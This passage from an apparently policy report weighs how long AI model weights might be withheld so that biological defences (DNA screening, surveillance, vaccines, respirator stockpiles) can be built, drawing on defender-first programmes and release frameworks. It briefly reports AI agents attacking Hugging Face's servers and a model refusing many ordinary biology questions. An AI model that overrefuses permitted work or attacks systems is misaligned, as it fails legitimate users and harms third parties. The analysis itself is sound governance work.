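|---|---|---|---|
| Elastomeric respirators with spare filters | 50 million | $1.5–2.5 billion | $2.5–3.5 billion |
| N95s, five a week | 6.5 billion | $3.3–6.5 billion | $6.5–13 billion |
| N95s, two a week | 2.6 billion | $1.3–2.6 billion | $2.6–5.2 billion |
| N95s, one a week | 1.3 billion | $0.7–1.3 billion | $1.3–2.6 billion |

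The ten-year costs assume that the government replaces N95s and both sets of filters once, after five years. They exclude storage costs, which would be lower for elastomeric respirators because these take up about 1.5% of the space of an equivalent supply of N95s.

Buying elastomeric respirators is clearly cheaper than supplying a new N95 every working day, but the first purchase costs about the same as supplying two N95s a week. A government could save money by planning for one N95 a week, but N95s tend to leak more after repeated use. Protection and storage are therefore as much a reason to buy elastomeric respirators as price is.

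### How long delivery takes

Delivering 50 million elastomeric respirators would take 25 months at 2 million a month and 10 months at 5 million. These rates are illustrative, because there seems to be no public figure for the industry's capacity. *The Four Pillars* suggests that the United States could stockpile 30 million by the end of 2027 for less than $500 million. If the order were placed at the start of 2027, meeting that target would require 2.5 million respirators a month at under $17 each, which is below current prices.

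N95 capacity is better documented. At AMMA's emergency rate of 125 million a month, making 2.6 billion N95s would take 21 months and making 6.5 billion would take 52, even if its members stopped supplying all other customers. Makers of elastomeric respirators would need to produce only 2.4 million a month to equip the same 50 million workers in 21 months.

A large order would also lead manufacturers to expand production. If output of elastomeric respirators started at 2 million a month and grew as 3M's N95 output did in 2020, it would reach 3.2 million in the third month, 4.5 million in the seventh and 8.6 million in the tenth. Manufacturers would fill the order in a little over 11 months instead of 25. This estimate may be optimistic, because 3M had emergency contracts and an experienced workforce, and elastomeric respirators need different moulds and materials.

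On that schedule, manufacturers would deliver 10 to 21 million respirators during an open-weight lag of four to seven months. Adding a three-month release delay would raise this to 21 to 39 million, if the government placed the order on the first day. The extra 11 to 18 million would be useful even though the stockpile would still be incomplete, because each respirator can protect one worker.

A rush order can leave factories without work afterwards. Walker and colleagues recommend spreading purchases over the products' shelf life, so that manufacturers have steady demand for years. For 50 million respirators with a ten-year shelf life, that means buying only about 420,000 a month. A government that also wanted early protection could place a large first order and follow it with smaller annual orders for filters and improved models.

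### From the warehouse to the worker

Approval is unlikely to hold up a purchase of existing models. NIOSH, the federal institute that certifies respirators, cut its average processing time from 100 days in 2024 to 65 days from mid-May 2025, according to AMMA (2026). New designs for hospitals also need the FDA's permission, which in 2024 they could get only under an emergency authorisation. Walker and colleagues recommend a single application to both agencies. A manufacturer could seek approval while it builds a production line, so a two-month wait for approval might not delay delivery.

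Fit testing is a bigger job. American employers normally have to arrange a medical evaluation and a fit test before a worker relies on a respirator. If each test takes 15 minutes, 50 million tests would take 12.5 million hours, or about 31 weeks for 10,000 full-time testers. OSHA, the workplace safety regulator, has relaxed its rules in past pandemics, and the Federation of American Scientists wants it to announce in advance when it would do so again. Relaxing the rules would get respirators to people sooner, but some would fit badly. A device that let wearers check the seal themselves would help.

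Some people cannot wear a tight-fitting mask, for example because they have a beard for religious reasons. They can use a powered air-purifying respirator, which blows filtered air into a hood or mask. Walker and colleagues cite the consultancy Gryphon Scientific, which recommends that these devices make up 10% of government stockpiles. *The Four Pillars* puts their price at $600–2,500 each. At that price, five million of them, or 10% of a stockpile for 50 million workers, would cost $3–12.5 billion, more than elastomeric respirators for the other 45 million. Cheaper designs would greatly reduce the total cost.

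How quickly masks reach people depends partly on where they are stored. During the COVID-19 pandemic, some ventilators from stockpiles arrived with parts missing. GAO, Congress's audit office, recommended that the government study the obstacles to delivering supplies to Native American tribes, and ASPR was still working on this in February 2025. The Federation of American Scientists proposes keeping respirators at workplaces, where each takes up about as much room as a large coffee mug. Staff could collect them the same day that disease surveillance gave an early warning. Central storage makes it easier to send masks to the worst-hit areas and to track expiry dates, so a country might want some of both.

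Hospitals also have to clean reusable masks and store them near where people work. In research presented at the experts' meeting, staff did not clean the masks well enough when they did it themselves. A central cleaning service can solve this, but a hospital has to organise it before an emergency. Using some elastomeric respirators routinely would give staff practice and let the hospital use up older filters before they expire.

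Surveys suggest that health workers would be willing to wear elastomeric respirators. A 2016 survey of 1,152 health workers found that they preferred them to N95s in high-risk situations. In a larger survey in 2021, about half preferred elastomeric or powered respirators to N95s, and the most common complaint was that they made communication harder. It is less certain that other workers would wear them. *The Four Pillars* assumes that people would be highly motivated if infection meant certain death, but most would see much less danger in a disease that killed one in 200. Workers would also need safe places to eat and sleep without a mask.

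### The case against a large stockpile

A stockpile costs money every year and may expire unused. After 2009 the federal government stopped replenishing its N95s, and many states have begun discarding the protective equipment they bought in 2020. Critics can reasonably expect the same to happen again. Masks also compete with drugs for funding. ASPR's preference for specialised products makes sense on this view, because a hospital can normally buy masks from a supplier but may have no other source for a smallpox drug.

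Hospitals cannot count on buying masks when every other hospital wants them too. Reusable respirators reduce waste, and employers can use them during flu outbreaks or wildfire smoke and then return them to storage. The Federation of American Scientists estimates that they cost around $3 per critical worker per year, while one infected employee can cost an employer $340 a day. It puts the chance of a pandemic in the next 20 years at 4% to 11% or more. At those odds, a respirator costing about $60 per worker over 20 years would pay for itself if it prevented two to four days of sickness absence per worker in a pandemic. The calculation leaves out deaths and any benefit in ordinary years, which would strengthen the case.

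Governments could also pay manufacturers for the option to buy masks at the start of a pandemic. This would avoid most of the storage and waste, but workers would go without protection until the masks arrived, and illness among factory staff could slow production. To protect the stockpile from budget cuts, the Federation of American Scientists suggests requiring organisations that receive federal emergency funding to keep one reusable respirator for each critical worker. The organisations could buy the respirators with that funding, and a later government would have to change the rule to end the purchases.

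Persuading a government to stockpile respirators may take longer than making them. BlueDot's *Respirator Stockpile Advocacy* estimates that it would take a two-to-three-year campaign to get one country to fund a six-month stockpile for critical workers and keep the stock in date. At 5 million a month, manufacturers could make 50 million respirators in ten months.

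## Giving defenders early access to AI models

An AI model may help people design a vaccine or find weaknesses in DNA screening software, but it cannot make a respirator. In a defender-first window, selected defenders use a model before its public release. The largest trial of this so far was in software security, where defenders can act on a discovery much faster than in biology.

### Project Glasswing

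On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that was unusually good at finding flaws in software. The company did not release it to the public. It gave access through Project Glasswing to 12 large companies, including Apple, Amazon, Cisco and Microsoft, and to over 40 other organisations. The aim was for them to find and fix flaws in important software before attackers had an equally capable model.

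Finding flaws turned out to be quick. Mozilla found 271 in version 150 of its Firefox browser before its release, according to Help Net Security's *May 2026 Patch Tuesday forecast* (2026). By 22 May the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes checking, reporting and patching them as the new bottleneck.

Patching was much slower. By the same date Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws to the maintainers of 281 open-source projects, and the Cloud Security Alliance counts only 97 confirmed patches, or 6%. For flaws rated high or critical, a news report reposted on longform.social gives 75 patches out of 530, or 14%. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly to give them time to design fixes. These counts date from only 45 days after the launch, so they are weak evidence of how many flaws the maintainers eventually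 fixed. In June Anthropic added about 150 organisations to the project and, in *Expanding Project Glasswing*, promised to shift its support from finding flaws to fixing them.

Outsiders have had trouble checking the results. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier called the project a fantastic PR move and objected that Anthropic would not release details. The security company VulnCheck reviewed Anthropic's public list of findings after five months and reported many discrepancies, although it considers AI tools very useful for finding flaws.

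The head start lasted four to five months. By mid-August the Chinese company Z.ai had a model, GLM-5.3, that was nearly as good at hacking as the leading American ones, according to *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (Axios, 2026). Z.ai also gave selected security partners access first, but the weights were public by about mid-September. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, considers GLM-5.3 the open-weight model that reached Mythos's level.

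### The disclosures of October 2026

In October 2026 several serious flaws in widely used software became public within a few days. The worst were in PHP, a programming language behind about 70% of websites. According to Sundararajan's *Black October*, two security teams had found the PHP flaws with AI models, one of them through an OpenAI programme for defenders. The PHP Foundation announced that a patch was coming, but details of the flaws leaked more than 12 hours before it was due. Hindustan Times' *Is the internet still safe?* reports that governments advised organisations to take affected systems offline. The first patch did not cover older versions of PHP, and volunteers did much of the work of fixing them.

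The head of the internet company Cloudflare said attempted attacks rose from thousands before the leak to millions after it. A few days later, Eastern Eye's *UK to spend £100m on AI biosecurity lab amid rising threat concerns* reported that none were known to have succeeded.

The number of flaws was also unusually high. Microsoft fixed more than 1,400 in its October update, up from nearly 1,000 in September, which was already about ten times the normal number. Attackers were known to be using only one of the October flaws, according to Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026). The American national database added nearly 17,500 new flaws that month, about four times as many as a year earlier. Patches can also cause failures. International Business Times' *'Patchpocalypse'* (2026) quotes a security company's chief executive who partly blamed recent outages at large companies on patching and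 configuration changes.

Lambert had argued a few weeks earlier that the world would have been "more or less fine" if the weights of Mythos had leaked in April. After the October disclosures he largely stood by this, but nervously, and he was no longer sure that "fine" was the right word. The limited damage so far could mean that the head start worked or that the warnings were exaggerated. It is hard to tell which, because nobody knows what attackers would have done with Mythos in April. Either way, the head start was too short for defenders to find every flaw. The PHP flaws came to light more than six months after Glasswing began, although researchers had suspected since 2004 that such attacks were possible.

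### Rosalind Biodefense

OpenAI released GPT-Rosalind, a model for life sciences research, in April 2026. In late May it launched the Rosalind Biodefense programme, which gives vetted developers free use of the model and helps them launch their products. Universities, non-profits, companies and government-affiliated teams anywhere in the world can apply. Their work can involve DNA screening, disease surveillance, outbreak modelling, protective measures or medical countermeasures. OpenAI separately gave access to selected American and allied government bodies with public health or biodefence duties.

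OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* names the first users and their plans:

- Fourth Eon Biosecurity is developing software that screens DNA orders by predicted function.
- Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, an American government laboratory, is combining AI, simulation and laboratory tests to find better candidates for medical countermeasures.
- The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory intends to use the model to screen altered enzymes for treatments and other countermeasures.
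- CEPI received access to support its 100 Days Mission, including work on the 2026 Ebola outbreak.

These are sensible choices, but OpenAI does not appear to have published a result from any of them. The best-known result from GPT-Rosalind since then is unrelated to biodefence. In October, according to Hindustan Times, OpenAI announced that about 2,000 AI agents had analysed existing data on roughly 8 million mouse brain cells in 32 minutes, looking for clues about Alzheimer's and Parkinson's disease. This shows how quickly the model can analyse data that scientists have already collected, but laboratories still have to test what it finds.

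The Ebola outbreak was an early chance to see whether access to the model speeds up vaccine development. CEPI had access within weeks of the outbreak's start, yet the first Bundibugyo vaccine took about as long to reach an efficacy trial as the COVID-19 vaccines had in 2020. This is weak evidence about the model, because there seems to be no public account of how CEPI used it. But most of the wait came after the first human trial had begun, when a better design tool could save little time.

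### Britain's AI Biosecurity Lab

In late October 2026 the British government announced a £165 million National AI Biosecurity Initiative. According to WAM's *UK to invest £100 mn in 'world first' AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026), £100 million is for a new AI Biosecurity Lab and £65 million for disease surveillance and countermeasures against priority pathogens.

AI companies are adding up to £200 million, mostly as credits for using their models. OpenAI has promised £100 million in computing and model credits, with access through Rosalind Biodefense. Anthropic has promised up to £100 million in credits, access and technical help. Google DeepMind will collaborate on research and "look to provide" access to its models. The British company Basecamp Research will contribute its own biological models.

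The lab will be an independent non-profit organisation. Its first tasks are to detect new threats earlier and speed up the development of vaccines, treatments and other countermeasures, according to The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain*. It will also work with Britain's medicines regulator on health emergencies and on rules for AI-designed medicines. This work could matter as much as access to the models, because new rules can shorten authorisation. The government has not announced an opening date or a director, so it is too early to say whether the lab's staff will have these models before other people have equally capable ones.

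Up to two-thirds of the lab's £300 million is in credits, which cannot pay for a clinical trial or a warehouse of respirators. The £65 million (about $87 million) can pay for physical work, but it would cover only one and a half vaccine projects the size of CEPI's agreement with Moderna for Bundibugyo.

Britain's largest investment in physical biosecurity is on a much longer schedule. In June 2025 the government committed £1 billion to a National Biosecurity Centre in Surrey, which will mainly study animal diseases. The centre is expected to open in the financial year 2033–34, about eight years after the announcement, according to Ngày Nay's *Chính phủ Anh đầu tư 1 tỷ bảng*.

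### What a model can speed up

A programmer who has fixed a software flaw can send the same file to every user at almost no cost, though users still have to test and install it, which can take weeks or fail. After a scientist designs a good vaccine, laboratories have to make and test it, volunteers have to take it in trials, a factory has to produce every dose, and a government has to buy the doses and pay staff to give them.

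| Stage | Where a model can help | What still takes time |
|---|---|---|
| Decision and funding | Summarising evidence, comparing options | Officials have to agree and find the money |
| Design | Proposing molecules, analysing sequences, writing software | Laboratories have to make and test the designs |
| Authorisation | Planning trials, drafting applications, checking documents | Researchers have to treat volunteers and follow them |
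| Production | Planning purchases, finding faults | Companies have to equip factories and make the goods |
| Deployment | Forecasting demand, planning deliveries | Staff have to deliver the product and help people use it |

Suppose a model cuts the design stage from four months to one. A software patch that also needs a month of testing and a month for installation would then take three months instead of six. A vaccine that also needs eight months of trials and six months of production would take 15 months instead of 18. The model saves three months in both cases, but only the patch would be ready within a five-month head start.

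Faster design could also produce drug candidates faster than laboratories can test them. The open-source maintainers could not keep up with reports of flaws, and drug candidates are far more expensive to test. A government that gives its scientists a better model may therefore also need to pay for more laboratory and trial capacity.

Of the biological defences, DNA screening software could benefit most from early access, because its updates are also software. The developer of a new protein-design model could give makers of screening tools access before release, so that they could look for designs their tools miss. They might need a longer head start than Glasswing's, because Microsoft's team took about twice that long to make its first patch. Surveillance networks can use better models to check suspicious sequences, but staff still have to collect the samples. Early access helps little with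 respirators, because good designs already exist and the remaining work is making, buying and fitting them.

Access alone is often not enough, even in software. In *Beyond Glasswing*, Ee and Kraprayoon (2026) argue that hospitals and water companies lack the staff to turn a powerful model into better security. They want governments to choose which defenders to help first, pay for tools that suit those defenders, and send engineers to install them. They liken this to Operation Warp Speed.

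### Defenders who are not selected

The technology companies' letter defending open weights, "Open Weights and American AI Leadership", appeared on 24 July 2026. It began with 25 signatories and had 77 within days, including OpenAI but not Anthropic, according to LeMagIT's *Défense de l'IA open weight*. AI Central's *Cui Bono* puts the number at more than 270 after two weeks.

The signatories accepted that a release cannot be undone, but argued that attackers will use advanced AI anyway, so defenders need comparably capable models. They also warned that relying on a few closed models could create single points of failure, according to Xinhua's *Tech companies, organizations urge U.S. support for open-weight AI models* (2026). On this view, a developer that withholds weights and picks a few partners slows down every other defender, including people with good ideas it doesn't know about.

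Safeguards on AI models can block legitimate work, including defence. In July, when Hugging Face investigated an attack on its servers by OpenAI's agents, the safeguards on leading closed models misclassified its defensive work as an attack and blocked it. Hugging Face used open-weight models instead, CBS News reports. Biologists have had similar trouble. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 refused many ordinary biology questions when it was first released. An update in August cut these false refusals by about 85%, and in September Anthropic began giving vetted life scientists wider access.

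Many signatories have a commercial interest in open models, as Anthropic does in closed ones. Amodei replied on 27 July that Anthropic had never advocated a ban. He wanted compulsory safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, whether or not its developer publishes the weights.

The letter's argument is stronger for software than for biology. Millions of organisations run software that they must protect, and no AI developer could vet them all quickly. Far fewer organisations build biological defences. A handful develop most of the DNA screening tools, and an AI developer could offer them all access within weeks. Vaccine companies, surveillance networks and public health laboratories are more numerous, but governments and funders such as CEPI already know most of them. Hospitals don't need access to the model because they use the finished vaccines and masks.

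AI companies can still choose too narrow a set of partners. Ee and Kraprayoon note that the first Glasswing partners were mostly large American companies, and a similar bias in biology would leave out vaccine makers and laboratories in poorer countries. A programme open to applicants worldwide, as OpenAI's is, reduces this problem if the company reviews applications quickly and accepts small teams.

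A release delay also restricts access less than the letter implies, because a developer can withhold the weights but still let the public use the model through its website. Website access does not help scientists who need to modify the model, whose work triggers its safeguards, or who cannot send patients' data to an outside company. They would have to use an older open-weight model until the delay ended.

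## What three, six and twelve months of delay would add

The same release delay can be long enough to build one defence and far too short to build another. This comparison assumes that funded work on each defence starts on the day a dangerous capability appears in a closed model. Open-weight models lag closed ones by 4–7 months, so defenders would have that long even without a delay. A three-month delay would give them 7–10 months, a six-month delay 10–13 and a twelve-month delay 16–19.

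### The defences side by side

In the table, (d) marks documented times from real projects or official timetables, and (i) marks times inferred from proposals, estimates or calculations. Everything in the last three columns is inferred.

| Defence | First useful step | Broad coverage | What sets the pace | 3 months add | 6 months add | 12 months add |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DNA screening software | Fix for one toxin: 1–2 weeks (d) | Tested patch: 10 months (d). Widely installed: up to 25 months (i) | Testing and installation | A tested patch, if the lag is 7 months | A tested patch, whatever the lag | The patch and 6–9 months to install it |
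| Compulsory DNA screening in the US | Published policy in full force: 11 months (d) | Law covering all suppliers: 23 months after it passes (i) | NIST's standards, and Congress | Preparation only | The policy in force, if the lag is over 5 months | The policy in force 5–8 months early |
| Metagenomic surveillance | Twice the sequencing in a running network: 3 months (d) | National system: 2–3 years (i) | Funding and access to samples | A pilot at a few airports | Early results from the pilot | More sites, but no national system |
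| mRNA vaccines | Converted factory: 5 months (d) | New factory: 33 months to about 4 years (d) | Human trials and construction | A converted factory, even if the lag is short | Early results from prototype trials | Reserved capacity in existing factories |
| Broad-spectrum drugs | More of an existing drug: 6 months (d) | New drug in the stockpile: 11 years (d) | Proof of safety and efficacy | More stock, if a contract exists | A first human trial of an old compound | More such trials, but no proof of efficacy without an outbreak |
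| Respirators | First deliveries of an existing model: about 1 month (i) | 50 million: 11–25 months (i) | The decision to buy, then production | 11–18 million more | About 29 million more | The rest of the order |

The respirator figures assume that manufacturers expand production as quickly as 3M did in 2020.

Most of the documented times come from a single case each, so they are less certain than they look. BioNTech converted its factory in five months during a pandemic, when it had a buyer for every dose, and a company would probably take longer in an ordinary year. The American screening policy has an official timetable, but nobody has completed it yet.

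The first steps also differ in value. Fixing the software for one toxin leaves it weak against others, while a converted factory can make hundreds of millions of doses a year.

Amodei is gloomier about defence. In Anthropic's July 2026 statement on open weights, he worries that models could quickly help people weaponise pandemic viruses, while defending against them is "a multi-year operational task in the best case". His example, Operation Warp Speed, doesn't fit very well. The United States had vaccinated half its adults about 16 months after scientists published the virus's sequence, and that was the time taken to respond to an outbreak. But the table's column for broad coverage mostly supports him. A national surveillance system, a new vaccine factory and a new drug each take at least two years. The exceptions are screening software, the American screening policy and, if production expands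 quickly, respirators.

### When a delay is decisive

Let B be the number of months that defenders have without a release delay. It consists of any advance warning plus the open-weight lag, minus the time lost before anyone starts work. A delay of D months decides whether a defence is ready in time only if

B < lead time ≤ B + D.

A defence with a shorter lead time would be ready anyway, and one with a longer lead time would be late anyway.

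If B is four months, a six-month delay makes the difference for defences with lead times of more than four months and up to ten. The tested software patch, at ten months, is right at that limit. 王 reports a 340-day phase-in for the American screening policy, a little over 11 months, so a six-month delay would be slightly too short for it. A twelve-month delay would raise the limit to 16 months, almost five months more than the policy needs.

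Changing B shifts this range but does not widen it. With a lag of seven months, the six-month delay is decisive for lead times between 7 and 13 months, which now includes the policy. If a government starts work a year before the capability appears and the lag is seven months, B is 19, and the same delay is decisive for lead times of 19 to 25 months. That is enough time for a law covering all suppliers, if Congress has already passed it. If the government waits until six months after the capability appears and the lag is four months, B is −2, and the six-month delay helps only with work that takes four months or less.

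The existing lag between closed and open models may be enough for some purposes. *Open Questions On Open Weights* argues that closed models have been about six months ahead for several years, which would leave time to prepare if open models threatened to take over, but it describes human misuse as more troubling. In biology, the six-month lag alone would give defenders time to double a network's sequencing or receive more of an existing drug, but not to finish a tested patch for screening software.

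In reality, neither B nor the lead time is known exactly. Suppose the American policy could take anything from 10 to 16 months, with every length equally likely, and B is 5.5 months. The chance that it is in force before the weights are public is then:

- zero with no delay or a three-month delay, because defenders have at most 8.5 months
- 25% with a six-month delay, which gives them 11.5 months
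- 100% with a twelve-month delay, which gives them 17.5 months

On these numbers, the policy gains nothing from the first three months of delay and gets most of its benefit from the last six. For respirators, the first three months already make a clear difference. The benefits therefore do not start or stop at any single length of delay.

### Partial coverage and late defences

The rule treats a defence as either ready or not, which suits a law with a starting date better than a stockpile. Suppose manufacturers deliver two million respirators a month and never expand production, so an order for 50 million takes 25 months. A six-month delay is not decisive under the rule, but it allows 12 million more respirators to arrive before the weights are public, enough for almost a quarter of the workers. For a defence that grows gradually, the benefit of a delay is the coverage reached after B + D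 months minus the coverage reached after B months.

The same increase in coverage can be more useful at one stage than at another. A government can give the first respirators to the workers it needs most, such as intensive care nurses and power station operators, so early deliveries help more than later ones. With DNA screening, the last few suppliers to adopt it may matter most, because an attacker needs only one that doesn't screen.

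A defence that arrives late can also be useful, because an attack may not come as soon as the weights are public. The table shows how long the weights would be public before each defence was ready, if B is four months.

| Defence | Lead time | No delay | 3-month delay | 6-month delay | 12-month delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tested software patch | 10 months | 6 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| American screening policy | 11 months | 7 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
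| Law covering all suppliers | 23 months | 19 | 16 | 13 | 7 |
| National surveillance system | 30 months | 26 | 23 | 20 | 14 |
| New vaccine factory | 33 months | 29 | 26 | 23 | 17 |

A six-month delay would miss the rule by a month, but it would be nearly as good as meeting it, because the unprotected period would still shrink from seven months to one.

The slowest defences also gain the full length of the delay. With a twelve-month delay, a new vaccine factory would open 17 months after the weights became public instead of 29. The factory would take just as long to build, so the gain comes from postponing the danger. A developer has to weigh that against a year in which researchers, companies and other defenders go without the weights.

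### A race against substitutes

So far, the date on which attackers get the capability has depended only on the lag and the delay. In practice, they might steal the weights, train their own model on a closed model's answers, or download a competitor's model. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, treats these routes as a race. Selected defenders get a model immediately, and the developer publishes the weights at the end of a defender-first window. Defenders get a head start only if they deploy their protection before the window closes and before the adversary finds an adequate substitute. The chance of this is

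m/(m + s) × (1 − e^(−(m + s)t)),

where m is the yearly rate at which defenders deploy, s is the yearly rate at which the adversary finds a substitute, and t is the length of the window in years. Each rate is one divided by the average time in years, so an average of four months gives a rate of 3. The first part of the formula is the chance that the defence comes before the substitute. The second is the chance that at least one of them arrives before the window closes.

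Suppose the adversary needs an average of four months to find a substitute and the window lasts six months. For a defence that also takes four months on average, the result is

3/6 × (1 − e^(−3)) = 47.5%.

For a defence that takes three years on average, m is one-third and the chance is about 8%. Other combinations give the following chances.

| Average time for the defence | Average time for a substitute | 3-month window | 6-month window | 12-month window |
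|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 4 months | 39% | 48% | 50% |
| 12 months | 4 months | 16% | 22% | 25% |
| 3 years | 4 months | 6% | 8% | 10% |
| 12 months | 2 years | 21% | 35% | 52% |

These inputs are illustrative. Four months is the low end of open-weight models' lag on general and cyber tests, and nobody seems to have measured how long a biological attacker would need to find a substitute. Commey also calls his inputs illustrative and draws his examples mainly from cybersecurity.

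The model is most useful for showing when a longer window stops helping. If substitutes take four months on average, extending the window from six months to twelve adds only two or three percentage points to the chance that a defence is ready in time, because the adversary has usually found a substitute within the first six months. If substitutes take two years, the same extension raises that chance from 35% to 52% for a twelve-month defence. A developer considering a long delay therefore needs to know how quickly others could supply the same capability.

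The formula overestimates the chance that slow projects will finish in time. It assumes that an unfinished project is as likely to finish in its first week as in any later week. Even without an adversary, a three-year project would then have a 15% chance of being complete within six months, but a vaccine factory that needs 33 months of planning and construction cannot be finished that soon. The formula gives a defence that takes exactly three years an 8% chance of beating a six-month window, when the actual chance is zero. For a defence that takes exactly four months, it gives 47.5%, but the chance is 37% because the defence succeeds only if the adversary takes longer than four months.

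The formula also counts a respirator order completed a week after the weights are public as a failure, although the masks would protect people in any later outbreak. Nor can everyone run a model as soon as it is published. Commey points out that Moonshot recommends at least 64 specialised AI chips for running Kimi K3, so an attacker without that equipment would have to wait for a smaller model or use a hosting company, which might notice the misuse.

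### Whom a delay holds back

Commey's main warning is that restricting a model can delay defenders more than capable adversaries when the adversaries find substitutes faster. If a state already has an equivalent model, withholding another gives no protection from that state and may deprive defenders of a useful tool.

People with few skills and little money have hardly any other way to get the capability, and Commey expects them to gain nearly the full benefit of a public release. They are also the novices Toner and OpenAI worry about. A delay should therefore be more effective against an amateur than against a state weapons programme, and a careful estimate would use a different substitution time for each.

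*Beware delaying public deployment* argues that the balance between attack and defence is probably worse for biological risks than for cyber risks, but that refusing dangerous requests hurts defenders less in biology. This also favours withholding the weights, because a company could still offer a hosted model that refuses dangerous biological requests. The refusals would have to be fairly accurate, since early versions of Claude Fable 5 turned away ordinary biologists too.

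Commey's full model compares four policies: keeping a model closed, giving defenders early access, publishing weights with safeguards, and publishing them with minimal restrictions. Across 2,048 combinations of inputs, publishing immediately with safeguards came out best in 43.6% and giving defenders early access in 31.3%. These percentages are not probabilities, and they change a lot with the ranges he chooses. They show only that no policy is best under every reasonable assumption, so a developer has to estimate the inputs for its own case.

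### Would the defences improve anyway?

Critics of a delay can point out that some defences are improving without one. NIST is due to work on screening standards whether or not anyone holds back a model, and the CASPER network added sites while companies were publishing weights freely.

A delay can help without speeding up a defence, because it moves the release to a date when more of the work is complete. Suppose a dangerous capability had appeared in a closed model on 5 November 2026, the day the White House published its screening policy. If open-weight models lagged closed ones by five months, weights with that capability would be public in early April 2027, about six months before the policy is due to be fully in force. A further six-month delay would move the release to early October, within days of that date, even if NIST worked no faster.

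The objection is stronger for defences that would be finished before the weights were public even without a delay, since waiting adds nothing to their readiness. It also doesn't account for defences getting worse. American wastewater monitoring sites may lose their funding, and many of the N95s in the national stockpile are probably past their shelf life. If those declines continue, protection against a model released in twelve months will be weaker than protection against one released today.

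The threat also changes during a delay. Monrad and colleagues write that technical advances over the previous six months have forced them to change their strategy for DNA screening, and that many current screening methods may be inadequate without further patches. They are optimistic about the solutions but say screening might become less robust than they had hoped. Holding back one model doesn't stop progress in other AI tools or in laboratory methods, so a developer can't assume that each extra month brings defenders a month closer to safety.

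### Who would start the work?

A more serious objection is that a delay does not make anyone fund or start a defence. The lead times in the table are based on work starting on the first day, but governments rarely start that soon. The White House promised to replace one policy within three months and took 18. A fixed deadline does not guarantee that work will be done on time either. Ram found that the guidance for the October 2026 screening standard was still missing days before the standard was due to start.

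Private efforts can have the same gap. Monrad and colleagues consider secure benchtop synthesizers necessary for their 2030 goals, yet as far as they know, nobody works on the problem full-time. A six-month delay would not help with that task until somebody takes it on.

A delay could even lead people to start preparing later. Suppose a health ministry plans to order respirators two months before a model's weights are due to be released. If the developer then announces a six-month delay and the ministry postpones its order by six months, it will still have only two months of deliveries before the weights are public.

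This objection is largely right, and Toner similarly says that using the adaptation buffer well will take several large and urgent projects. The objection is a reason to arrange the defensive work at the same time as the delay. A developer could wait to announce a delay until a government has signed a respirator contract or funded NIST, or could pay for some of the cheaper work itself. Microsoft's software project had twelve named contributors, and a large AI company could easily fund a project of that size. There is no clear example yet of a release delay that caused a government to build a biological defence.

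### What if a rival releases first?

One company's delay may add little time if its rivals are close behind. Suppose three developers are ready to publish equivalent models four, five and seven months after the capability appears in a closed model.

| Who waits six months | First release | Extra time for defenders |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | Month 4 | None |
| The first developer | Month 5 | 1 month |
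| The first two | Month 7 | 3 months |
| All three | Month 10 | 6 months |

The first developer gives up six months, but defenders gain only one, so it may reasonably decide that the delay isn't worthwhile. If all three developers wait, each still gives up six months, but defenders gain the full six.

Coordination would need to include Chinese companies. Amodei accepts that the compulsory safety tests he wants would work only if China took part. He thinks limited cooperation on biological weapons may be possible because China would benefit too. Z.ai has already restricted GLM-5.3 to selected partners before publishing it, but only for about a month. A three-month voluntary agreement is easier to keep than a twelve-month one, because a company that breaks a longer agreement gains a larger lead.

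### Fixed dates and milestones

A developer can publish weights on a fixed date or wait until certain conditions are met. A fixed date is simple. Companies and health agencies can plan around it, and outsiders can see whether the developer keeps to it. But the developer would release the weights on that date even if no one had used the delay to prepare.

Several recent proposals would make release depend on conditions. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) calls for a tiered approach to release. *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, by Thinking Machines, an American company that publishes open-weight models, describes giving access first to selected defenders, then to the public with monitoring, and eventually releasing the weights. Defenders can also adapt a model on the company's computers before anyone else can download it. The company wants to widen access only when evidence about the model and society's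 defences supports it, and says that a model held back today may become safer to release as those defences improve.

The framework by Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, makes this idea more formal. The Chinese organisation Concordia AI and the developer Z.ai wrote it together. It judges the risk of a release on four dimensions:

- **Deployment environment:** where and under what rules people will use the model
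- **Threat source:** who might cause harm with it, and with what resources
- **Enabling capability:** what the model can do after somebody removes its safeguards
- **Societal resilience:** how well society can withstand and recover from the harm

The first three factors determine how much danger a release creates, and the fourth determines how much society can absorb. The same model can therefore be too dangerous to release one year and acceptable the next, even if its weights stay the same. Tse and colleagues give compulsory checks on DNA orders as an example of resilience. By this reasoning, putting the American screening policy into force could help move a model below the threshold.

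The framework then sorts releases into three zones. A developer can publish a green-zone model in full. For the yellow zone, Tse and colleagues recommend a restricted or gradual release, and for the red zone they recommend suspending release until a new evaluation. They set no standard length for a delay.

They also do not specify a measurable level of resilience. They want developers to make an overall judgement instead of testing each dimension separately. An overall judgement can cover cases that a checklist would miss, but it also lets a developer that wants to publish decide that society is ready. Thinking Machines admits that it does not yet know how to measure readiness.

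According to Tse and colleagues, Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3 once its safety evaluations and release preparations were complete. The company could meet those conditions by itself. Waiting for defences is different, because a condition such as "most DNA suppliers have installed the patch" depends on other people, and somebody would have to check whether it had been met.

Another difficulty is that defences vary by country. Tse and colleagues refer to the resilience of the society that receives a model, but anyone with an internet connection can download open weights. The American screening policy doesn't cover orders in other countries, and a pandemic can start in a country with no surveillance network. A developer would have to decide whether a milestone in one country is enough or wait for progress in several.

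Commey recommends tying defender-first windows to concrete results, such as tested patches and protected systems. For biology, a developer could use milestones like these:

| Defence | Possible milestone | Who could check it |
|---|---|---|
| Screening software | Updated tools catch 90% of realistic test orders | NIST |
| American screening policy | NIST has verified several screeners and HHS has published its supplier list | Anyone, from public records |
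| Surveillance | A network has doubled its sequencing and tested a written rule for alarms | Public health agencies |
| Respirators | The first 10 million have reached employers | ASPR or an outside auditor |

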